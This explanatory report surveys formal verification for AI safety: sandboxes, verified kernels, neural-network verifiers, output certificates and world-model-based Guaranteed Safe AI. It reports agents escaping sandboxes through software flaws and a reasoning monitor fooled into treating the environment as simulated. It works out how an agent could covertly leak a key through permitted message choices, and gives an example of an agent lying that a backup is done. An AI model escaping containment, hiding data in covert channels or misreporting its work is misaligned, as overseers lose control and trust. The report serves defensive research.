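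Anthropic also checked its newer monitors against the incidents, and those that can block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious case because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Blocking the network connection would have worked however the model or the monitor classified the environment.

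Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, explains that OpenAI's agents had only one permitted route to the internet and escaped their environment through previously unknown flaws in the software that controlled that route. An internal team had noticed suspicious activity in late May, but OpenAI did not act until July.

This case complicates one of Moon and Varshney's main arguments, that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. The theorem does hold for more capable models, because it covers every possible action. But a more capable model is better at finding flaws in the software that the theorem assumes works correctly, so a developer who expects such a model also needs strong protection underneath the framework.

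### Sandboxes and verified kernels

The usual protection is a sandbox. It can contain code that an agent writes for itself, which is hard to support with a narrow list of permitted actions. But a sandbox's rules usually capture little of what an action means. If they let an agent reach a mail server, they won't necessarily control who receives the emails.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) explains that ordinary containers, a common type of sandbox, share the host computer's kernel, so a single kernel flaw can let a program escape. Kata Containers gives each group of programs its own kernel inside a lightweight virtual machine. gVisor handles most requests to the kernel in a separate program, which slows down some kinds of work.

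Moon and Varshney point out that engineers test and audit sandboxes but do not usually prove them correct. They recommend using a sandbox with a verified framework. The framework blocks forbidden actions, and the sandbox limits the damage from bugs beneath the framework. However, *SideKernel* (2026) reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most users of AI coding agents don't run a sandbox.

Engineers have proved some systems software correct, most notably seL4, a very small kernel that keeps programs separate. Heiser (2026) considers its proofs still unrivalled in breadth and depth. In August 2026, the verification company Proofcraft (2026) finished proving that seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors prevents programs from learning information without permission. Earlier proofs had shown that the kernel's code matches its specification and that programs cannot change data without permission.

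These proofs have assumptions too. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of low-level assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code that the proofs don't cover. The hardware must also work correctly, and devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proofs don't rule out timing leaks, where one program learns something by measuring how long operations take. Researchers are working on a proof that would, but Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* explains that it depends entirely on new guarantees about how the hardware behaves.

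A developer could use seL4 to support effect exclusivity by running the agent in a compartment connected only to a verified framework. This would remove Linux from the trusted computing base. The developer would still have to connect the kernel's proofs to the framework's, and Sison describes a long-standing gap between what seL4's specifications provide and what verified programs need.

A full proof takes a lot of work, which is hard to justify for an agent that sorts photographs. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* predicts that testing will be enough for most of the skills that developers add to agents, and that only the few with serious consequences, such as making payments, will need full proofs.

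### What permitted actions can carry

Even if every assumption holds, an agent can use permitted actions to leak a secret. Suppose an agent can read an encryption key and may send only ready-made messages, choosing one of 8 recipients and one of 4 templates. There are 8 × 4 = 32 = 2^5 possible messages, so each message can carry 5 bits. A hundred messages can carry 500 bits, more than enough for a 256-bit key.

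To leak the key, the model would split it into 5-bit groups and use a table to encode each group as one of the 32 messages. An accomplice who had the same table and could see the messages could then reconstruct the key. Every message would follow the policy, and none would contain anything suspicious.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the same difficulty in ordinary software. A customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Even the bill for using the program could hide a message to the owner. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take much more drastic measures.

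He also identified covert channels, which nobody designed for communication. For example, a program can send a message by varying how heavily it uses the computer, and another program can read it by measuring the changes in speed. An agent could similarly encode information in the timing of its messages.

| What the model chooses each time | Bits each time | Times needed to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
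| Whether to send one fixed message | 1 | 256 |
| One of 8 recipients and one of 4 templates | 5 | 52 |
| The same, plus the minute within an hour | 10.9 | 24 |
| 64 characters of free text | At least 256 | 1 |

*These figures assume that an accomplice can see every choice, including the timing where it matters.*

An accomplice who is only one of the eight recipients would see less. If messages go out on a fixed schedule, each time the accomplice receives either nothing or one of four templates. These five outcomes can carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, so 100 messages could reveal about 232 bits. That would leave only about 15 million possible keys, which a computer could try quickly.

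Lampson's strict solution lets the customer decide what goes into each channel, for instance by working out the bill in advance. The Agenra system can apply the same idea to an agent that sends a report to a colleague. The address comes from a company directory, the text comes from a trusted program that selects the public parts of the report, and the agent can try to send it only once. The model can still choose whether and when to send the message, but it cannot write the text or change the recipient.

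Such limits can interact in unexpected ways. Shivakumar and colleagues describe an agent that must delete file A and then file B, and has a single-use permission for B followed by one for A. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up, and the agent can no longer delete B. Agenra can check whether such a change would break existing tasks. In a test of 51 changes, it approved all 21 that broke no tasks and none of the 30 that did. But a change that breaks no tasks can still be unsafe, for example if it lets the agent send the report twice.

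Lampson's less demanding solution is to accept some leakage but limit its rate. At one 5-bit message a day, leaking the key would take 52 days. If the company replaced the key every month, at most 155 bits of any one key could escape through the choice of messages. Limiting the rate works much less well for a medical diagnosis, because it may fit into a few bits and nobody can replace it.

Rate limits protect large secrets much better than small ones. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contain 1.12 trillion bits, so copying them out 5 bits at a time would take 224 billion messages. Small secrets are safest when kept away from the model altogether. Eisenach and colleagues warn that in L3M, an agent that can read a key can copy it into a file it is allowed to publish.

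### Harm that breaks no rule

Boundary proofs don't guarantee that the model tells the truth. Suppose an agent has permission to send messages to its user but not to delete files. It never makes a backup, but it tells the user that the backup has finished and the originals are safe to delete. The user then deletes the files. The proof is still correct because the agent stayed within its permissions.

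Moon and Varshney exclude deception and manipulation from their guarantee for this reason. Eisenach and colleagues also note that none of L3M's tokens restrict what the model writes to its user. Their framework can send an irreversible action to a person for approval, but a misleading explanation from the model might persuade that person to agree. The proof also doesn't show that a permitted action is a good idea, because that would require a specification of the action's effects in the world.

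Lampson recognised that a confined program might still do its job badly, and saw no general technical solution except certifying the program. But he noted that bad work, unlike a leak, leaves the customer with the incorrect results as evidence. That evidence helps someone who can test a program the agent has written, but is much less help to someone who follows bad medical advice and can't judge it until the harm is done.

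## Mathematical certificates of what a model will output

A verified framework controls what an agent can do, but the agent's user may still act on a wrong answer. Other certificates cover the answers. They can bound a model's outputs for a range of inputs before anyone uses the model, or accompany a single answer so that the user can check it without trusting the model.

### Following a range through a network

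Interval bounds replace every number in a network's calculation with a range. For example, a tiny network with two inputs might calculate h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and then output y = 2h − 1, where a positive y means a drone may land. ReLU, a step found in many networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

If the sensors read 1 and 0, and each may be wrong by up to 0.1, then x₁ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [−0.1, 0.1]. The difference x₁ − x₂ is between 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. ReLU leaves this range unchanged because it contains no negative numbers. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives [0.6, 1.4], so y is positive for every input in these ranges.

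The ranges become loose because they don't record how values depend on each other. If a later layer calculates h − h, the answer is always 0, but subtracting the range [0.8, 1.2] from itself gives [−0.4, 0.4]. In a deep network this extra width builds up from layer to layer, until the final range allows any answer and interval bounds can't prove the network is safe, even if it is.

### Lines and case splits

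Tighter methods write the bounds on each value as formulas in the network's inputs. In the example, h is exactly x₁ − x₂, so h − h cancels to 0. ReLU makes this harder when its input could be positive or negative, because no straight line matches it. If the input z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2 and at least αz for any slope α from 0 to 1, so the verifier can choose the slope that gives the tightest bound.

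Suppose the verifier has to prove that this score never exceeds 0.6:

```
score = ReLU(z) − 2 × ReLU(z − 0.5),   with z between −1 and 1
```

Intervals prove only that the score is at most 1. Using the upper line for the first ReLU and a lower line with slope 0.25 for the second gives (z + 1)/2 − 0.5(z − 0.5). This equals 0.75 for every z, which is a closer bound but still too high.

The verifier then splits the problem at z = 0. When z is negative, both ReLUs output 0, so the score is 0. When z is positive, the first ReLU outputs z, and a slope of 0.5 for the second gives z − (z − 0.5) = 0.5. The score is below 0.6 in both cases, which proves the property.

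Researchers call this branch and bound. If a case remains undecided, the verifier splits it again, and it can also search for an input that breaks the property. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the tool α,β-CROWN won the latest annual contest between verifiers. Its α part searches for the best slopes, its β part includes the conditions of each split in the bounds, and a graphics processor speeds up the calculation.

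Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs could have 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. But in a small region of inputs, many ReLUs never switch between zero and positive, so the verifier can usually ignore most of these cases.

As Großmann noted, though, no known method is fast for every network. This is because a network can encode a logic puzzle, a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" that must all hold. If k is the number of true parts in a condition, ReLU(1 − k) is 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. A verifier that can tell whether some input makes all these values 0 can therefore solve the puzzle, which is NP-complete in general. The competition included 100 networks built from puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved them all, so a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be manageable at this size.

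### The sizes verifiers can handle

The competition's networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, either by proving that a network had the stated property or by finding an input that violated it.

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
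| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

*Results for α,β-CROWN on four groups of questions, from Ladner and colleagues.*

VGG16 was also the largest network the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A language model with 70 billion parameters is about 500 times the size of VGG16.

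Attention, like size, can make a network harder to verify, because it multiplies together values that all depend on the input, and straight lines approximate such products poorly. α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 questions about the vision transformers unsettled, even though these models are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the transformer questions had already been filtered to remove easy ones, while some of the VGG16 questions allowed a change to only one pixel.

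Developers can train networks to be easier to certify, for instance by capping how fast their outputs change. One contributor to the competition trained six image classifiers with another such method. The most accurate recognised 85% of test photographs, but for only 60% could α,β-CROWN prove that the answer was correct and would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. A narrower network recognised 84%, but α,β-CROWN could certify 66%, partly because it ran out of time on fewer photographs. For changes of up to 8 levels, the certified share fell to about 35%.

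These proofs hold against an attacker who knows every weight and can choose any change within the limit. They don't cover an attacker who rotates the photograph or puts a sticker on the object, because that usually changes some pixels by far more than the limit.

### When the verifier is wrong

Anyone who relies on such a proof has to trust the verifier, which is a large program. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or as missing its counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN had one such answer. Another tool had 955, mostly because it failed to produce a valid counterexample, and its developer blames a late bug for some of them.

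False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool finds an input that refutes it. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 vision transformer properties, while the overall winner managed 123. ACT may have found a better method for these networks, but its reported proofs in this test were unlikely to be refuted because the filtering had also removed most questions with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

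Rounding is another reason a proof may not hold for a network as it runs. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a real network rounds at every step, and different software may round differently. These differences can change the network's answer when an output is extremely close to the boundary between two answers.

Vibecheck came second. Two researchers made it in two months using Claude Code, mostly with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. It settled 3,108 questions, and none of its answers were marked wrong. That is impressive for code written by AI, but this is evidence from tests, and nobody has proved Vibecheck correct. Ladner and colleagues hope future competitions will require verifiers to output proofs. If a small, simple program could check those proofs, users would no longer have to trust the verifier itself.

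### Certifying with noise

Randomised smoothing works on larger networks because it treats the network as a black box. Like the averaging that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed against planted backdoors, it runs the model on many noisy copies of an input, but it takes the most common answer instead of the average. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how far an attacker can move the input without changing the result:

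```
R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)
```

Here σ is the size of the noise and p is the probability that the model gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. A share p of the area under a bell curve lies to the left of the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the average. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so noise of size 0.5 gives a certified radius of about 1.16.

To see why, suppose the attacker moves the input by a distance d, which shifts the cloud of noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, all the wrong answers lie in the direction of the move, and the probability of the right answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). A move of 0.5 lowers this probability from 99% to about 91%. It reaches 50% only at a distance of 1.16, so the right answer remains the most common at any shorter distance.

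The user has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If all of 1,000 copies give the same answer, the user can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies agree, the radius rises only to about 1.9. The certificate also covers only the smoothed system, so someone who runs the original network once gets no guarantee.

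Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters. They certified correct answers on 49% of test photographs against changes of size 0.5. A change of size 0.5 spread evenly over a photograph's 150,528 colour values would alter each value by only about a third of one brightness level, although an attacker could also concentrate it on a few pixels.

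### Why distance is a poor measure of meaning

Two photographs with very similar pixel values usually look the same to people, but two sentences with similar wording can have very different meanings. "Take two tablets" and "Take ten tablets" differ by one word, but confusing them could be fatal. A chatbot should also recognise that users who ask "Are you a robot?" and "Is there a human on the other end?" want to know the same thing, even though the questions have few words in common.

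Embeddings capture some similarities in meaning, but they can also place opposites close together, because words such as "hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences. A certificate for all embeddings within some distance of the input's embedding may therefore cover sentences that should get a different answer and miss paraphrases that should get the same one.

In safeNLP, one of the competition's tests, researchers tried to build a better region. The test's sentences come from medical queries and questions about whether a chatbot is human. For each sentence, the researchers generated misspellings, word changes and paraphrases meant to keep its meaning. They turned each version into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box containing all the lists. The verifier then had to prove that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gave the same answer everywhere in the box.

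The winning tool proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a counterexample is a list of numbers and may not correspond to any real sentence. A paraphrase that nobody generated may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover the larger network that turns sentences into numbers, so users have to trust that it represents the meaning of the sentences well.

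### Bounds on a language model's replies

Another approach is to fix the prompt and work out how likely the model is to give an unacceptable reply. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Sampling a few replies can easily miss the unlikely ones. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead searches the possible replies systematically, starting with the most likely.

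Suppose a reply must not contain a private phone number. The model's first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.7 and "555" with probability 0.3. After "Sorry", the model stops with probability 0.8, so the complete reply "Sorry" has probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. After "555", the model completes the private number and stops with probability 0.5, so that reply has probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A checking program accepts the first reply and rejects the second.

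The remaining 0.29 is unexplored, so the chance of an acceptable reply is between 0.56, if all of it turns out to be bad, and 0.85, if all of it is good. If the developer requires at least 0.9, the prompt has already failed and the search can stop. Otherwise, BEAVER extends the most likely unfinished reply and updates the bounds. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of search resolves all replies above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the model.

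BEAVER was tested on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Most of the prompts had system instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour. A prompt counted as risky if BEAVER could prove that the chance of an unacceptable reply was above 10%. For Llama-3.3-70B, BEAVER proved this for 279 of the prompts that invited toxic text, while a method based on random sampling proved it for 34 with the same limit on computing. Random sampling often produces the same replies again.

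The number of prompts certified as safe varied much more between models. On the toxicity task, BEAVER certified 142 prompts as safe for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, but only one for Llama-3.3-70B.

Wadhwa and colleagues used the same method to show a limit of monitoring a model's reasoning. They took reasoning in which two models had drafted secure code, then bounded the probability that the final answer would be insecure. The final answer was certified risky for 22% of these drafts from one model and 49% from the other, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the problem.

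BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt, but the replies were at most 16 or 32 tokens long, roughly a sentence. The number of likely replies grows rapidly with length, so the method can't yet cover a page-long reply. The user also needs access to the model's token probabilities. The bounds apply only to the tested prompt and one standard way of choosing tokens at random, and they depend on the program that checks the replies. For toxicity, this program was a neural network, so a harmful reply that it misclassified as harmless counted as acceptable.

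### From one prompt to many

A company can extend these results to a large collection of prompts by testing a random sample. If none of 300 sampled prompts is risky, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the collection is. Wadhwa and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to show that the five models were unsafe. They counted a prompt as risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of revealing a leaked email address in response. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in their privacy collection were risky for each model.

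Moon and Varshney describe two related tools from 2026. C³LLM estimates the risk in multi-turn conversations and finds failures that single-question tests miss. Lumos is a programming language for describing collections of prompts and calculating statistical certificates for them. It can also be used with models that interpret driving scenes.

These certificates help estimate how often ordinary users will meet a problem, but an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random and can write one that was never in the collection. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite test can rule out an adversary who interferes only after the system is certified.

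### Shorter proofs from understanding a model

Checking every input would rule out rare failures, but it is possible only for very small tasks. If the task is to find the largest number in a list, and there are 64 possible numbers, there are about 17 million lists of four numbers and more than 10^36 lists of 20. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues studied transformers trained to do this task on short lists. The models had one layer and fewer than 10,000 parameters, and the researchers used knowledge of how a model works to shorten the proof of its accuracy.

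The transformers attended mostly to the largest number and copied it to the output. A proof can therefore use measurements of how much more attention each number gets than each smaller one, and how much the smaller ones could still affect the output. This requires checking combinations of only a few numbers at a time, which is much less work than checking every list.

Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but a more accurate understanding of the model made the guarantees stronger. The main difficulty was small irregularities in the weights that followed no obvious pattern. A short proof can't account for how they interact, so it has to assume that they all push the answer in the wrong direction. A large language model has millions of times as many parameters as these transformers, and nobody understands its workings nearly as well.

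### Proofs for a single answer

Often a user needs to know only whether one answer is right. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, applies this idea to programs. For example, an operating system might receive a small program from a stranger, along with a proof that the program reads only the memory it is allowed to read. The operating system checks the proof against the code before running it. If someone has changed the code so that it breaks the rule, no valid proof exists and the check fails. The user has to trust the checker and the rule, but not the program's author, so the author could be an AI model.

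Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum trained models to give a proof with each answer in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). Their example was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 36, the model answers 12 and gives the numbers 1 and −2 as its proof. A checker confirms that 12 divides both numbers and that 1 × 84 − 2 × 36 = 12. Any number that divides both 84 and 36 must also divide this result, so no common divisor can be larger than 12.

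If the model answers 6 instead, it cannot prove that answer. Six divides both numbers, but every sum of multiples of 84 and 36 is a multiple of 12, so no pair of numbers will give 6. The checker rejects every wrong answer, whichever model produced it and however the attacker trained that model. But a model can also give the right answer with a bad proof, and the user then has to treat the answer as unproved.

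The test model had 6.3 million parameters. Trained on examples of successful proofs, it proved its answer about 60% of the time. When the examples also included the intermediate steps of the calculation, the rate rose above 90%. The experiment shows that a model can learn to supply proofs, but because ordinary software can easily find common divisors, it doesn't yet show that this helps with tasks that only a model can do.

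Models can also write proofs in Dafny or in Lean, another language with a built-in checker. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave standard models thousands of specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the Dafny problems and 27% of the Lean problems. The two sets contained different problems, so the gap doesn't reflect only the difference between the languages. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced Lean proofs for five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

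Those results predate the much stronger models of 2026, including the one that wrote Moon and Varshney's proofs for PocketFlow.

### What the author meant

A checker compares a proof with the theorem as written, which is how one nearly empty PocketFlow specification passed. Similar mistakes can be hard to see even in a single line. Suppose a bank wants to prove in Lean that a payment never overdraws an account, and an AI writes this condition:

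```
balance − payment ≥ 0
```

If the balance and payment are natural numbers, Lean rounds any negative result of a subtraction up to 0. A balance of 50 minus a payment of 80 is then 0, which satisfies the condition. The theorem is true for every payment, so its proof is valid but doesn't rule out any payment. The condition should have been that the payment is no larger than the balance.

A specification can also leave out a necessary requirement. If a sorting program only has to return a list in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

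A person has to read the theorem, even if nobody needs to read the proof. Reading only the theorem can save a lot of work, since the rule for sorting fits in two lines while a fast sorting program may run to hundreds. It is much harder to read the specification of a large program when that specification is itself long. For medical advice or a business plan, nobody knows how to write down what a good answer is, so a model has no theorem to prove.

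## Proving safety against a model of the world

Suppose a water company lets an AI system control how fast a storage tank fills. A proof about the surrounding software can guarantee that the pump receives only permitted commands, but not that the tank won't overflow, because that also depends on how much rain falls and how fast the tank drains. To prove something about consequences, engineers need a mathematical description of the part of the world that the system affects.

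*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name Guaranteed Safe AI for a family of designs built around a model of the world. Each design has three parts: the world model, which describes what could happen after each action; a safety specification, which states which outcomes are acceptable; and a verifier, which determines whether the AI system meets the specification in the world model.

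### The formal definition

The AI system is represented by a policy, π, a rule that takes everything the system has observed and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. For a state of the world s and an action a, the three parts are:

```
world model     m(s, a)  =  a set of probability distributions over
                            the next state and the next observation
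specification   ψ(π, m)  =  a number from 0 to 1
verifier        V(π, m)  =  a set of possible values for ψ(π, m)
```

The system qualifies if every value in the verifier's set is acceptable. For instance, ψ could be the probability that a town avoids a flood, and a regulator could require it to be at least 0.999.

The world model gives a set of distributions because engineers often don't know the exact probabilities. If they know only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 40%, the model includes every probability in that range, and the proof has to hold for all of them. The definition also requires the model to cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to allow for more possibilities than can really occur.

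Dalrymple and colleagues grade the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No measured assurance |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, checked against scientists' models | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
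| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomised tests |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with physics | Logic, with neural networks defining some human concepts | Automated attacks |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | Automated attacks that use the system's internal states |
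| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Tests that would cover every input if run forever |
| 7 | | Everything people want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Proven limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. The grades don't reflect how hard each level is to achieve, and nobody is close to a level 7 specification. A single system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a less rigorous one of the people around it.

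### A tank that must not overflow

Let h be the water level in centimetres. Every minute the AI chooses u, the change in level that the pump and drain should produce, which can be anything from −3 to 5.

```
world model:     next h = h + u + w,  with w between −1 and 1
specification:   h ≤ 100 at every minute
```

The error term w stands for everything else that affects the level, such as rain, leaks and an imprecise pump. A small checking program sits between the AI and the equipment. It allows the AI's choice if h + u + 1 is at most 100, and otherwise opens the drain fully, so that u = −3.

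The proof has to show that if the level is at most 100 now, it will be at most 100 a minute later, whatever value w takes. If the checker allows the AI's choice, the next level is at most h + u + 1, which the checker has confirmed is no more than 100. If the checker opens the drain, the next level is at most 100 − 3 + 1 = 98. A tank that starts at or below the limit therefore never exceeds it. The proof assumes nothing about the AI, so it would hold even if the AI were trying to cause a flood.

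*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes a more general version of this arrangement, called a simplex architecture. A complicated controller runs the system most of the time, and the verifier only has to show, over a short period, that a simple backup could still recover from whatever the complicated controller does.

### When the error bound is too small

Now suppose a storm can raise the level by 2 centimetres a minute. If the level is 95 and the AI requests a rise of 4, the checker calculates 95 + 4 + 1 = 100 and allows it. The storm adds 2, the level reaches 101, and the tank overflows. The proof contains no mistake, but it applies only to a tank where w never exceeds 1.

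Raising the bound to 2 would solve this problem. The checker would refuse the request, and draining a full tank would leave the level at 99 or below. But engineers can't set the bound as high as they like. If w can stay above 3, the rain outpaces the drain and no controller can keep the tank from eventually overflowing. The company would need a bigger drain before anyone could prove the tank safe.

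Engineers who can't be sure a bound always holds may still be able to say how often it fails. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the guarantee holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With a one-in-a-million chance of error each minute, this minimum probability is 99.86% for a day but only 59% for a year.

They therefore suggest approving a system for limited periods and checking the model's predictions while it runs. If the level in a half-empty tank rises faster than the model allows, operators can switch to the backup in time, but a nearly full tank may overflow before they have any warning. This is still monitoring, but operators look for errors in the world model and don't have to recognise bad intentions in the AI.

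Developers can also estimate the risk from data. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) gives a method for agents whose actions pass through a shield, a program that restricts what they can do. The method uses logs of past behaviour to calculate an upper limit on the probability that any AI behind the shield reaches an unsafe state. The limit holds with a chosen level of confidence, and developers can replace the AI without recalculating the limit. However, the theorem assumes that the developer has correctly specified which states can follow each action, so a missing state would void the guarantee.

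The world model is therefore part of the trusted computing base, along with the sensor, the drain and the checker. An attacker who falsified the rainfall records could make the error bound too small without tampering with the AI. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) recommends testing against attackers who target a model's dynamics and its estimates of uncertainty.

### Why proponents think it is worth the trouble

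In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. They would require even an AI that nobody understands to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. A gatekeeper, a simple program like the tank's checker, would check the proof before allowing the action.

The plan depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. AI can do the difficult search for proofs, which gets easier as AI improves. The AI-written proofs for PocketFlow have since supported this part of the argument.

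Proponents also doubt that testing can ever be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. However, the effects of a general-purpose AI are much harder to measure than the loads on a bridge or the strength of its steel.

They also argue that a dangerous AI would need accurate predictions to carry out complicated plans, so an accurate world model must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because a proof that a building is secure has to cover every route in, and a burglar only needs to predict one. The AI might also make its predictions using weights that nobody can audit.

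They also argue, more modestly, that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A regulator can then challenge the assumption about rainfall before a storm arrives.

### What ARIA has built

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has a budget of £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. Ammann writes in the revised plan from May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that the programme originally set out to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of building consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

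In November 2025 the agency cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. The agency redirected the money towards tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs.

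ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It had hypothesized that dangerous AI might not become openly available, but said that rapid progress had disproved this. A gatekeeper offers little protection against someone who can download a powerful model and run it without one. Ammann, who took over as director, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

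Much of the work so far is groundwork. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, which are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A team led by the company HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built mathematical models of how those chains operate. ARIA has not reported an AI controller running a real physical system under a full guarantee.

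ARIA is now inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week sprints, while a separate team attacks the results. It hasn't announced the first winners yet. Software is much easier to start with, because the model mostly has to describe a computer and the messages an attacker can send it. Guarantees for physical systems remain largely untested. The change doesn't show that they failed, because ARIA gave speed and urgency as its reasons. The revised plan keeps power grids, transport and medical devices as later goals.

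### Cells and people

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect code would leave the other 80%.

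Biology is harder still to model. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to verify that the risk from a given DNA sequence stays below a strict limit. Dickson replies that predicting how a new virus affects a person would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

Ammann answers that a safety proof doesn't need such precise predictions. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus in, the virus is safe in this respect. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because it allows for more dangers than really exist.

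This reply removes the need to simulate a body, but the remaining task is far beyond current science. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds points out that the task would involve quantum chemistry and that much of human biology is still unknown. DNA can also cause harm without a virus, for example if someone inserts it into a cell's genome.

Omohundro offers a more practical version in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and engineers would prove that a DNA-making machine cannot produce anything else. That proof looks achievable because it concerns only what the machine can make. But the board would still have to decide which sequences are biologically safe, without a proof that its decisions are right.

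Over-approximation also works for some human behaviour. A self-driving car's world model could allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, without predicting where they want to go. After two seconds, the pedestrian could be anywhere within 6 metres of where they started. The car can plan around that on a wide road, but on a narrow street it might never be allowed to move.

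For a chatbot, the equivalent assumption would have to cover anything a person might do after reading a message, so almost no message would pass. Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on the choices of individual people. Hatfield-Dodds finds this frustrating, because advocates use closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, but argue that it is necessary because of powerful general AI. Ammann answers that securing power grids and other infrastructure would limit the damage from a rogue AI, even if nobody had proved anything about that AI. This is a good reason to fund the work, but relying on it means giving up the claim that proof can make general-purpose AI safe.

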